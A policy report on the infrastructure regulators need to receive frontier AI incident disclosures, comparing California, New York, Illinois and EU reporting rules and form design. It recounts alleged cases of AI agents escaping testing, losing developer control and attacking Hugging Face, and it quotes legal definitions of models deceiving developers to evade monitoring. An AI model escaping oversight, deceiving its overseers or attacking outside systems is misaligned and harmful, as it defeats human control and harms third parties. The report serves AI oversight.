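# The information infrastructure regulators need to receive and act on frontier AI disclosures

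## What developers disclose and what happens to a report inside an agency

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A small number of companies train them, and until recently those companies mostly decided for themselves what to tell governments about the models. California, New York and Illinois have now enacted laws that include incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute study that compares the laws. The European Union's AI Act also contains reporting duties. Such duties achieve little unless a public office can receive, understand and act on what the companies send.

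A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models above a legal threshold for computing power or capability. A "large" frontier developer also exceeds a revenue threshold. A disclosure is information about a frontier model or its risks that a developer sends to a government agency, whether or not the law requires it. The receiving agency is the public body the developer sends the disclosure to, even if that body can't enforce the law.

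In California, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives frontier AI disclosures. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page links to a portal for reports of critical safety incidents and for periodic summaries of developers' conclusions about catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The California Legislature allowed both developers and members of the public to report incidents, and set up the channel for summaries for large frontier developers.

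### Three kinds of disclosure

An incident report describes a single event that either caused harm or could have but did not (a near miss). California and New York call a reportable event a "critical safety incident", and the EU calls it a "serious incident". Incident reports are rare, urgent and only partly structured. Fixed fields can hold the date, the model's name and the systems involved, but the developer needs free text to explain what the model did, how staff noticed and what they believe went wrong. The first report often lacks detail because the developer is still investigating when it files, so the agency has to expect a follow-up that completes or corrects it.

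Evaluation results come from tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. They are long and technical, and a score means little unless the reader knows which tools the model had, how many attempts it got and whether its safeguards were switched on. California's summaries of internal-use risk also belong in this category, although they give an analyst much less to check than the assessments they summarize.

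Compute figures are the smallest disclosures. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and a developer may disclose only one number per model and a note on how it was counted. The number matters because it can determine which developers a law covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study requested by California's governor, cites thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in a 2023 US executive order that has since been rescinded. Such a figure is easy to store but hard to verify.

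Serious incidents may be less rare than reports of them, because some fall below the legal reporting threshold. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that in July 2026 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models, for roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state held that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold of its frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53).

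So a short list of reports may reflect a narrow legal definition rather than few incidents, and that definition may change. The California governor's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and recommends expanding incident reporting. If the state adopts that proposal, an agency that built its systems for a handful of reports a year could receive more than it planned for.

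### Why agencies depend on what developers send

Developers run the tests, keep the logs and pay for the computing. An outside body can study a released model, but it cannot see a training run, a failed safeguard in an internal experiment or a result that the company chose not to publish. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a 2025 conference paper, attribute this gap to limited expertise inside government, poor visibility into proprietary systems and the use of trade secrecy. They give the example of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who warned publicly in 2023 that advanced AI could create biosecurity risks. The evidence came from internal studies with domain experts that the company had not made public, so officials could not check the warning. Financial filings do little to fill the gap, because the AI risks that listed companies describe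 in them tend to be too general for technical use.

Aviation authorities can inspect new aircraft technology, and financial regulators get privileged access to new products. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasted their position with the weaker one of AI regulators, at a time when almost no AI reporting law was in operation. The US executive order at the time required developers to hand over "information, reports, or records" about training the most powerful models but didn't specify what those had to contain. Public collections of AI failures existed, one with more than 2,000 reports, but they covered tangible harms from systems already in use and left out near misses and anticipated risks.

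Kolt and colleagues proposed sorting reportable information by who should see it. Only governments would receive details of development and deployment, including computing resources, because these are commercially sensitive. Governments, independent experts and other developers would all receive information about safety incidents, evaluation results and safeguards, though a developer would have to contribute reports before receiving any. Kolt and colleagues admitted that it is unclear whether anyone besides governments should receive information about the newest alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as intended), because it concerns both a model's capabilities and the means of reducing its risks.

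Kolt and colleagues also named four qualities that a government recipient needs: the security to protect sensitive material, the technical competence to draw conclusions from it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and the independence to respond impartially. This list is still a good test of a receiving agency. An agency with only three of these qualities can fail, for instance if it understands a report but has no power to act on it. They thought that governments would have to build this combination over time, and that specialist cyber and biosecurity agencies might be better recipients for reports in their own fields.

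*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as relying on companies, which hold much of the expertise, to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims.

Events since July have exposed two weaknesses in relying on developers. The first is that a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, even when reporting is mandatory. According to the complaint, OpenAI says that it became aware of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. This is a good reason to take reports from users and victims too. Bommasani and colleagues recommend mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users.

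The second weakness is that requesting information after an incident works badly. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, and refused to give details of the full set of incidents. OpenAI disputes this. In a statement, it points to its detailed technical report, a separate independent report and its notices to affected organizations, and promises to keep sharing information with the Attorney General (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has yet resolved the dispute, but even on OpenAI's account, the company largely chose what to publish and in what form. An agency that wants comparable facts about every incident has to specify them before the incidents happen.

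### The steps between arrival and outcome

Once a disclosure reaches the agency, it should pass through seven steps. Each is simple in principle, but if any one is missed, the work done at the others can be wasted.

| Step | What the agency does | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Takes in the disclosure through a known channel, records the time and sends an acknowledgement | Nobody can prove when the developer filed, or that it filed at all |
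| Identification of the sender | Confirms that the sender acts for the developer, or records that the sender is someone else | A hoax can enter the record as a company's own admission |
| Check for completeness | Compares the disclosure with the required contents and asks at once for what is missing | Analysts find the hole weeks later, when the developer may have deleted the logs |
| Triage | Sorts disclosures by urgency, credibility and subject | A dangerous incident waits behind routine paperwork |
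| Analysis | Works out what happened, how strong the evidence is and whether earlier reports fit the same pattern | The agency accumulates an archive and learns nothing from it |
| Decision | Has a named official close the case, demand more, warn others, refer it or open an investigation | Good analysis changes nothing outside the building |
| Feedback | Tells the sender the outcome, shares lessons and corrects the form or the criteria | Developers see no point in careful reports, and the form keeps its faults |

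A report rarely moves straight through the agency. The agency returns incomplete reports to the sender, and a follow-up report can make a routine case urgent, so staff have to link each new document to the right case. The most important step also differs among the three kinds of disclosure. Triage matters most for incident reports, because a delay of a few hours can matter. Evaluation results usually need analysis most, but one that reveals a dangerous capability should be treated as urgently as an incident. Compute figures need little triage, but the agency has to check them against other evidence and decide whether the developer or the model falls under the law.

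California's portal takes reports from developers and the public through the same link. That is sensible, given how OpenAI learned of the July attack, but a company's account of its own model is different evidence from an outsider's. The record therefore has to identify who submitted each report and keep the two kinds separate from the start.

Triage depends heavily on which events the law makes reportable. Bommasani and colleagues warn that reporting systems in other fields have sometimes had criteria so inclusive that they risked "drowning signal in noise", and they advise starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it after regular reviews. Gailmard and colleagues likewise want mandatory reports only for narrowly defined, severe events at first, with a voluntary channel for the rest. The Hugging Face case shows the risk of this approach, because a narrow definition did not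 cover the kind of event that the public would most expect the state to hear about. Starting narrowly is still defensible if the agency does revise its criteria during the feedback step. California has amended its data breach law several times to cover more types of information, on evidence of new threats.

Feedback is also the step an agency can most easily skip, because skipping it doesn't harm any single case. The harm comes later, when people report less. Some evidence suggests that compliance is low even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines, and Bommasani and colleagues conclude that reporting works better when the reporters share an interest in the result. They suggest letting agencies pass anonymized findings to other companies. A developer that receives a useful warning from a competitor's incident has a reason to describe its own incidents properly.

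### Useful speed

The right measure for public safety is useful speed, meaning the total time from a developer's discovery of an event to the agency's decision about it. Agencies tend instead to measure the part of the process they control, such as the days between opening a file and closing it.

> Useful speed = days until filing + days in the queue + days of analysis + days until the decision

According to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it if it poses no imminent threat. Suppose a developer files on day 15 and the report waits in a queue for ten days. An analyst opens it on day 25 and needs five days to review it. If an official then decides immediately, the decision comes on day 30.

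The agency's five-day analysis took up only a sixth of the month. The agency had nothing to read for the first half, and the report then sat in the queue for another third. Software that doubled the analyst's pace would save two and a half days, while triage that sent the report straight to an analyst would save ten. If the developer filed on day 1, the decision would come on day 16 with the same queue, or on day 6 without it.

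Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks, the last of them in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that rate, a developer releases about two more models in the 30 days between discovering an incident and hearing the agency's decision. The decision can still be useful, because models released so close together may well share weaknesses. Gemini 4 Neon scored only one point above Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index of general ability, and Bommasani and colleagues note that a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards, can often work on many others. But the agency needs a way to find out which of the models released since the developer wrote its report have the same fault.

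Ziosi describes a dilemma for policymakers, in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting can leave the public exposed. At least for single incidents, an agency can resolve this by treating each type of decision separately. A confidential warning to other developers can be based on a thin first report, since the agency can correct it the following week. An amendment to the reporting criteria should wait for a pattern across many reports. The agency therefore needs a separate time target for each type of decision, and the target for warnings should be in days.

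The sum leaves out the time before the developer discovers the incident. Faster processing cannot shorten that delay, but a report from a second source can. In July, the victim, Hugging Face, knew about the attack before the developer, OpenAI, did. Under a reporting rule that covered such attacks, Hugging Face could have filed with the state on the day it alerted OpenAI, and the agency in the example above would have decided on day 15, even with its queue.

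## What the law requires developers to report, and to whom

California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in almost the same words, but they set different deadlines and give their agencies different powers. The EU imposes two reporting duties, one on developers of the most capable general-purpose models and one on companies that supply AI systems for sensitive uses such as hiring or border control. In December 2026, only California's law and the EU's duty on model developers bind frontier developers in practice. The New York and Illinois laws will apply from 1 January 2027.

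### California

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the compute threshold for a frontier developer at 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, and covers companies that have only begun to train such a model. The revenue threshold for a large frontier developer is $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Any of four events is a critical safety incident:

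- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury follows;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in doing so shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

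The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or assault without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

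Three of the four events therefore require actual harm. Developers must report the fourth, deception, even if no one has been harmed, so it is the only near miss that SB 53 covers.

A developer has 15 days to report an incident to Cal OES, but must disclose it within 24 hours if it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The 24-hour disclosure goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the incident, which may be a police force or another public safety agency. Cal OES could therefore hear about the most urgent incidents second-hand, or days later. The Act doesn't require those agencies to pass the disclosures on, so Cal OES needs an agreement with them to do so.

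Cal OES must collect four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short, plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a frontier model. The list omits the model's name, whether the incident is ongoing, and what the developer has done about it. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but doesn't have to, and the Act gives Cal OES no power to compel answers to its questions. This is a serious gap because first reports are often incomplete.

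Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES summaries of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify to Cal OES in writing. The Act doesn't list what a summary must include, so a developer could comply with a few paragraphs.

Cal OES must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public, with no deadline for either. The office can pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it can't fine anyone or order a developer to fix a model. The Attorney General enforces the Act and can sue only large frontier developers, for up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents but face no civil penalty under the Act if they don't.

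From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because there are so few frontier developers, anonymity will be hard to preserve in a year with only two or three incidents.

Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report serious dangers or violations to the Attorney General, and the Act protects them from retaliation. The Attorney General publishes a separate annual report on these disclosures. A whistleblower's account and the company's account of the same event may therefore go to different offices, and someone has to put them together.

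### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is now close to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the March 2026 amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, and delayed the law's start to January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, lists the same four reportable events as California's law and requires the same four items in a report.

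The deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. Because of the "or", a developer could argue that the 72 hours hadn't started because it was still investigating and had determined nothing. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a better rule. Its 72 hours run only from reasonable belief, so a developer can't postpone the deadline by prolonging its investigation.

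The difference between California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline matters even to a slow agency. With the ten-day queue and five-day analysis assumed earlier, the agency would decide on day 30 under California's deadline and on day 18 under New York's.

New York gives the work to a new office inside its Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. This office has several powers that Cal OES lacks. It can make rules, including ones that add reporting requirements, and it charges large frontier developers for the cost of running the system. It also requires each of them to file a disclosure statement every two years naming its owners and three contacts, and can fine a developer $1,000 for each day the statement is missing. The contact list is a small but useful requirement because staff will know whom to call when a report arrives incomplete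 or from an unfamiliar sender.

Illinois requires a similar statement every year. It also requires developers to report incidents to the state's Attorney General at the same time as to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The Attorney General, who enforces the law, therefore has the report from the start, whereas California's enforcer has to wait for Cal OES to pass it on. New York and Illinois also give their agencies a say in the schedule for internal-use summaries, so developers can't set it alone.

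Illinois is the first US state to require an annual independent audit of large frontier developers (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits start in 2028 and cover the section of the Act on safety frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Incident reporting is in another section, so an auditor would check the developer's procedures for identifying incidents, which are part of its framework, but has no express duty to check that every incident was reported to the state. Unlike California and New York, Illinois also requires developers to publish the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format.

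Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the California, New York and Illinois laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. That covers practically every major frontier developer in the world. From January 2027, developers will therefore have to report the same incident to all three states. New York and Illinois could receive their reports within three days, and California, where many of these companies are based, up to 12 days later. All three states provide for developers to comply through an equivalent federal reporting rule instead, if there is one.

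### The European Union

The AI Act's term "serious incident" is broader than "critical safety incident" in most respects. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition has no threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion, but the harm must have happened, so near misses are excluded.

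Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). Models with systemic risk are the most capable ones, whose effects could spread widely through the EU market. Providers must report relevant information and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", but the article doesn't set a deadline in days. The reports go to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. These providers must also notify the Commission when a model passes a compute threshold.

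The reporting deadlines come from the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarizes the commitments: a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, an update every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. The American statutes don't require these follow-up reports.

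Developers must report within two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. BCLP attributes both deadlines to the AI Act, but the five-day deadline binds developers through the Code and is not among the deadlines in Article 73 of the Act.

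The Code also requires reports to contain much more than the American laws do. A report must include the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's part in it, corrective actions and a root cause analysis. Signatories must look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a clear way to report problems to them.

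Companies may fear that a report will be treated as an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission does not consider reporting a serious incident to be one, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, though the firm doubts whether this will hold in practice. The three American statutes contain no such assurance. New York's comes closest by preserving a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible.

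Article 73 applies instead to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or control medical devices. Providers must normally report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives shorter limits of ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. Providers can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

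Two further rules in Article 73 are worth copying elsewhere. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. No American state has set its agency such a deadline.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It made three changes that affect reporting, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows in marked-up text.

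First, some reports under Article 73 now go to the AI Office instead of a national authority. This applies to high-risk systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group of companies, and to AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office then passes the information to the authority in the provider's home country. If a frontier developer sells its own products, the AI Office will receive most reports about both its models and its systems. Exceptions include safety components in critical infrastructure, so national authorities will still receive reports of some incidents with the two-day deadline.

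Second, the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably produce few reports before the end of 2027. Article 55 has applied since August 2025 and does not depend on those dates.

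Third, the AI Office gained powers over the systems it supervises. It can demand information, inspect premises, order a company to explain its system, require it to keep data and documents, and impose daily penalty payments to enforce a demand. The Commission's powers to request information about the models themselves, get access to them or have them recalled began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

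### The regimes side by side

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois Act | EU Article 55 with the Code | EU Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Frontier developers; the public may also report | Same | Same | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same four events | Same four events | Serious incident | Serious incident |
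| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement |
| Required content | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, internal use or not | Same four items | First three items; the state's form must also cover internal use | Timeline, harm, victims, chain of events, model's role, corrective action, root cause | No list in the article; the first report may be incomplete |
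| Channel | Cal OES online portal | Mechanism that the new office must set up | Mechanism that the agency must set up | Report to the AI Office, with a Commission template | Report to the competent authority |
| Recipient | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems |
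| Recipient's powers | Review and refer; the Attorney General can sue large developers | Review, refer, make rules, charge fees, fine for missing statements; the Attorney General can sue large developers | Review, refer, charge fees, fine for missing statements; the Attorney General can sue large developers | Demand information, get access to models, order recalls | Investigate and order corrective measures; must act within seven days |
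| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026, but high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
| First annual report | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 | None in Article 55 | None in Article 73 |

### China and the US federal government

China regulates online services and networks rather than frontier models as such. The Cyberspace Administration of China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a provider that finds illegal content to stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and an algorithm filing. The same agency's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set much shorter deadlines than any Western AI law. Operators of critical infrastructure must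 report the more serious incidents within one hour. An AI failure that is neither a content violation nor a network incident could fall outside both sets of rules.

US federal law imposes no general duty on developers to report frontier AI incidents. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. Crowell & Moring reports that the order contains no compute threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency choose which models it covers. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) puts the period of government access at up to 30 days before release.

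Developers may be under more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. Lawfare also reports that in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A state agency can't assume that federal officials will tell it what they have learned from a model. Even if they did, early access to a model wouldn't replace a report of what went wrong.

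### The Hugging Face attack as a test of the definitions

The July attack on Hugging Face is the best available test of these triggers. The state concluded that it fell below SB 53's threshold, and going through the four events shows why.

No one has reported a death or injury, which rules out both the model-weights event and the loss-of-control event. The loss-of-control event is still the closest match, because the Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents.

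The incident also partly fits the category of a materialized catastrophic risk, because the conduct that can make a risk catastrophic includes an autonomous cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control. But it lacked the required scale, since nothing suggests harm anywhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The remaining category is deception, which does not require anyone to be harmed. However, a model can escape a test environment without deceiving its developer in the Act's sense, and the state's conclusion implies that the state found no qualifying deception either.

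The event would not have been reportable in New York or Illinois either, because both states copied the definition. Their shorter deadlines would therefore not have applied.

The EU's AI Act counts more kinds of harm than SB 53, which requires an injury, but unlike SB 53 it may not cover models still under development. Under the Act, serious harm to property is enough for a serious incident, and so is a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, which might include data protection. But the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. A lawyer could argue that an agent loose on the public internet falls under the exception for testing in real-world conditions, but an unplanned escape fits that exception poorly. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models that a company is still using only for research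 or prototyping.

The California Legislature used a broader definition of "critical safety incident" in the same Act's chapter on whistleblower protection. There, unauthorized access to a model's weights counts if it leads to property damage, even without an injury. Loss of control still counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so this definition wouldn't have covered the July attack.

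The narrow definition limits reports from victims as well as developers. Anyone who reports through California's public channel must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and Hugging Face could not have done so truthfully.

### Narrow or broad triggers

The Governor now favours broader incident reporting, but there are good reasons to keep the triggers narrow rather than simply delete the words about death and bodily injury.

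One reason for the injury requirement is legal certainty. SB 53 does not define "loss of control", and requiring an injury limits what that vague term covers. People can usually agree on whether someone was hurt, but they will agree less easily on whether an agent that ignored one instruction, or kept working after a command to stop, was out of control. Without the injury requirement, penalties of up to $1 million per violation would lead cautious developers to report everything, while aggressive ones would argue that nothing qualified.

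The volume of reports is also a concern. A duty to report every loss of control could create the noise that Bommasani and colleagues warned of. OpenAI alone allegedly admitted to more than 80 losses of control in testing, and Crowell & Moring cite projections that the number of models above 10^26 operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Broad reporting triggers may also discourage companies from looking for failures. A developer has to notice and record a near miss before it can report one. If each record could end up with the Attorney General, managers have a reason to monitor less closely. The EU's assurance that a report is not an admission of guilt helps, but it does not protect a company from what investigators find afterwards.

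An injury requirement for loss-of-control incidents defeats the law's purpose, because the first report arrives after someone is hurt. The Legislature's findings describe timely reports as the way to inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks" and to let them respond when dangerous capabilities appear. A small autonomous cyberattack is good evidence that a larger one is possible, so an agency responsible for catastrophic risk should want to hear about it even if it injures no one.

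The arguments for narrow triggers are stronger for failures that stay inside the laboratory than for those that reach other people, so the law could treat the two differently. Developers would promptly report any loss of control that affects people or computer systems outside the company, whether or not anyone is injured. An outside effect is nearly as easy to establish as an injury, and the victim can confirm it. Developers would report contained near misses every three months, sending totals and short descriptions with their internal-use summaries. This rule would have required a prompt report of the July attack. The other losses of control at OpenAI would have appeared in the quarterly figures, as long as they had no effects outside the company.

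SB 53 barely provides the voluntary channel that Gailmard and colleagues want for less severe events. It expressly encourages developers to voluntarily report only critical safety incidents in models below the frontier threshold, so they have no obvious way to report a near miss in a frontier model. Voluntary reports would also tend to come from the most careful companies. Mandatory quarterly totals would at least show which companies had reported no incidents.

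California will probably need new legislation to make such a change, because Cal OES has no general power to add reporting duties. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from January 2027, but this duty covers only "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", not the definition that failed in July. The Illinois agency can recommend changes in its annual reports, the first of which is due by January 2029.

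New York's office could move sooner, since it can consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. Nobody has tested whether that power extends to events outside the statutory definition, and a developer might well challenge a rule that covered them. The office could start with a rule less open to challenge, such as requiring follow-up reports after a critical safety incident, because the legislature specifically mentioned such information when it gave the office rulemaking power.

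## Designing the incident report form

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the July attack on Hugging Face, but that the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. By November, the European Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Regulators could use a form to ask every developer most of those questions at the outset, in the same words.

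A good form follows a schema, a fixed specification of the fields, their types and their permitted values. The schema lets software check a report on arrival, for instance by flagging a discovery date that falls before the event began. It also lets a second agency read the record without asking the first what the entries mean.

### What happened to swap data

US financial regulators have tried specifying what information must be reported while leaving the format open. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required dealers to report their swaps, which are contracts to exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate or a borrower's default. The reports went to private databases that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) could search.

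Reporting began at the end of 2012. The CFTC's rules listed what dealers had to report but not the format, so even dealers that reported correctly used their own internal names for products and terms, and the CFTC could not combine their reports. Products had no common identifier, and identifiers for companies were only just coming into use. In a speech in March 2013, Scott O'Malia, then a CFTC commissioner, said that the data was not usable. Staff could not even find the "London Whale", the huge credit positions on which JPMorgan had lost more than $6 billion the year before.

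The repair took about ten years. International standard-setters published guidance in 2017 and 2018 on common identifiers for transactions and products, and on definitions for the most important fields. In 2020 the CFTC rewrote its rules and specified the format and permitted values of more than a hundred fields. Since December 2022 the databases have had to reject reports that fail specified checks, and dealers have had to compare the stored records with their own. The product identifier has been required since January 2024.

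Frontier AI incidents are far rarer than swaps. If there are only 20 a year, an analyst can read every report, so an AI agency could manage for some time with a poor vocabulary. Missing identifiers would cause problems much sooner. From January 2027, three states and the AI Office may each hold a report on the same event, and even a careful analyst won't always be able to tell whether two vague reports describe the same event.

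### The forms that exist

California requires four items, the fewest of any current form, and New York copied them. The Commission's template for general-purpose models with systemic risk dates from 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, and follows the Code of Practice. It has nine items, by act legal's count. Besides the timeline, harm, chain of events, model, response and root cause analysis, a provider must give the available evidence of the model's involvement, any recommendations for the authorities, and related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. The root cause analysis and the patterns can wait until after the initial report. The patterns are valuable because they may be the AI Office's only source of information on near misses, which are not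 reportable on their own in the EU.

The Commission put a separate draft template for high-risk systems out for comment on 26 September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). This template, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)*, is much more structured, with a single date format and tick boxes for eight categories of incident. It closely resembles the form that EU medical device makers use, and one field still refers to the "manufacturer". It also has fields for a serial number, a lot number and a firmware version, which suit a device such as an infusion pump better than a model that a company can update on its own servers at any time.

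The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a common reporting framework in 2025 with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems (2025) aims to align with the OECD framework wherever possible, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) shows that the two still differ considerably. The Commission's draft focuses on identifying the product and counts only users among the people affected. The OECD framework also covers how autonomous the system was, whether several systems interacted, whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and which groups were harmed, including people who never used the system.

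Two proposals from 2026 go further in making reports usable by machines. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems, consulted 49 experts and built an open-source form for reporting flaws in AI systems. Sidhu and colleagues drafted a template for initial, follow-up and final reports.

| Form | Size | Most useful feature | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
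| California SB 53 | 4 items | Separates internal use from other use | No model name |
| Commission, general-purpose models | 9 items, 7 at first | Chain of events, evidence and near-miss patterns | No date of discovery among the nine items |
| Commission, high-risk draft | 5 sections | Status and reference number for each report | Product fields designed for devices |
| OECD framework | 29 criteria, 7 mandatory | Wide range of affected groups and causes | Asks for detailed causes early |
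| FLARE-AI | Up to 30 fields, 6 required | One report can go to many recipients | Not formatted for regulators |
| Sidhu and colleagues | 17 required fields | Marks dates as known, estimated or unknown | No field for corrective action |

### Fields that software can check

Drug regulators have the most mature model for an incident report form. The International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on technical standards, maintains a format called E2B(R3) for reports of suspected side effects. Each report is a text file with labelled fields and covers one patient. It has sections on the report itself, the person who made it, the patient, the reaction, any test results and the drug, as well as a narrative of the case.

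The format for reporting suspected drug reactions has well over a hundred possible fields, but a valid report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. An AI regulator could set a similar minimum: a reporter, a model or product, an event and an approximate date. It should accept any report that contains these and ask for the rest later.

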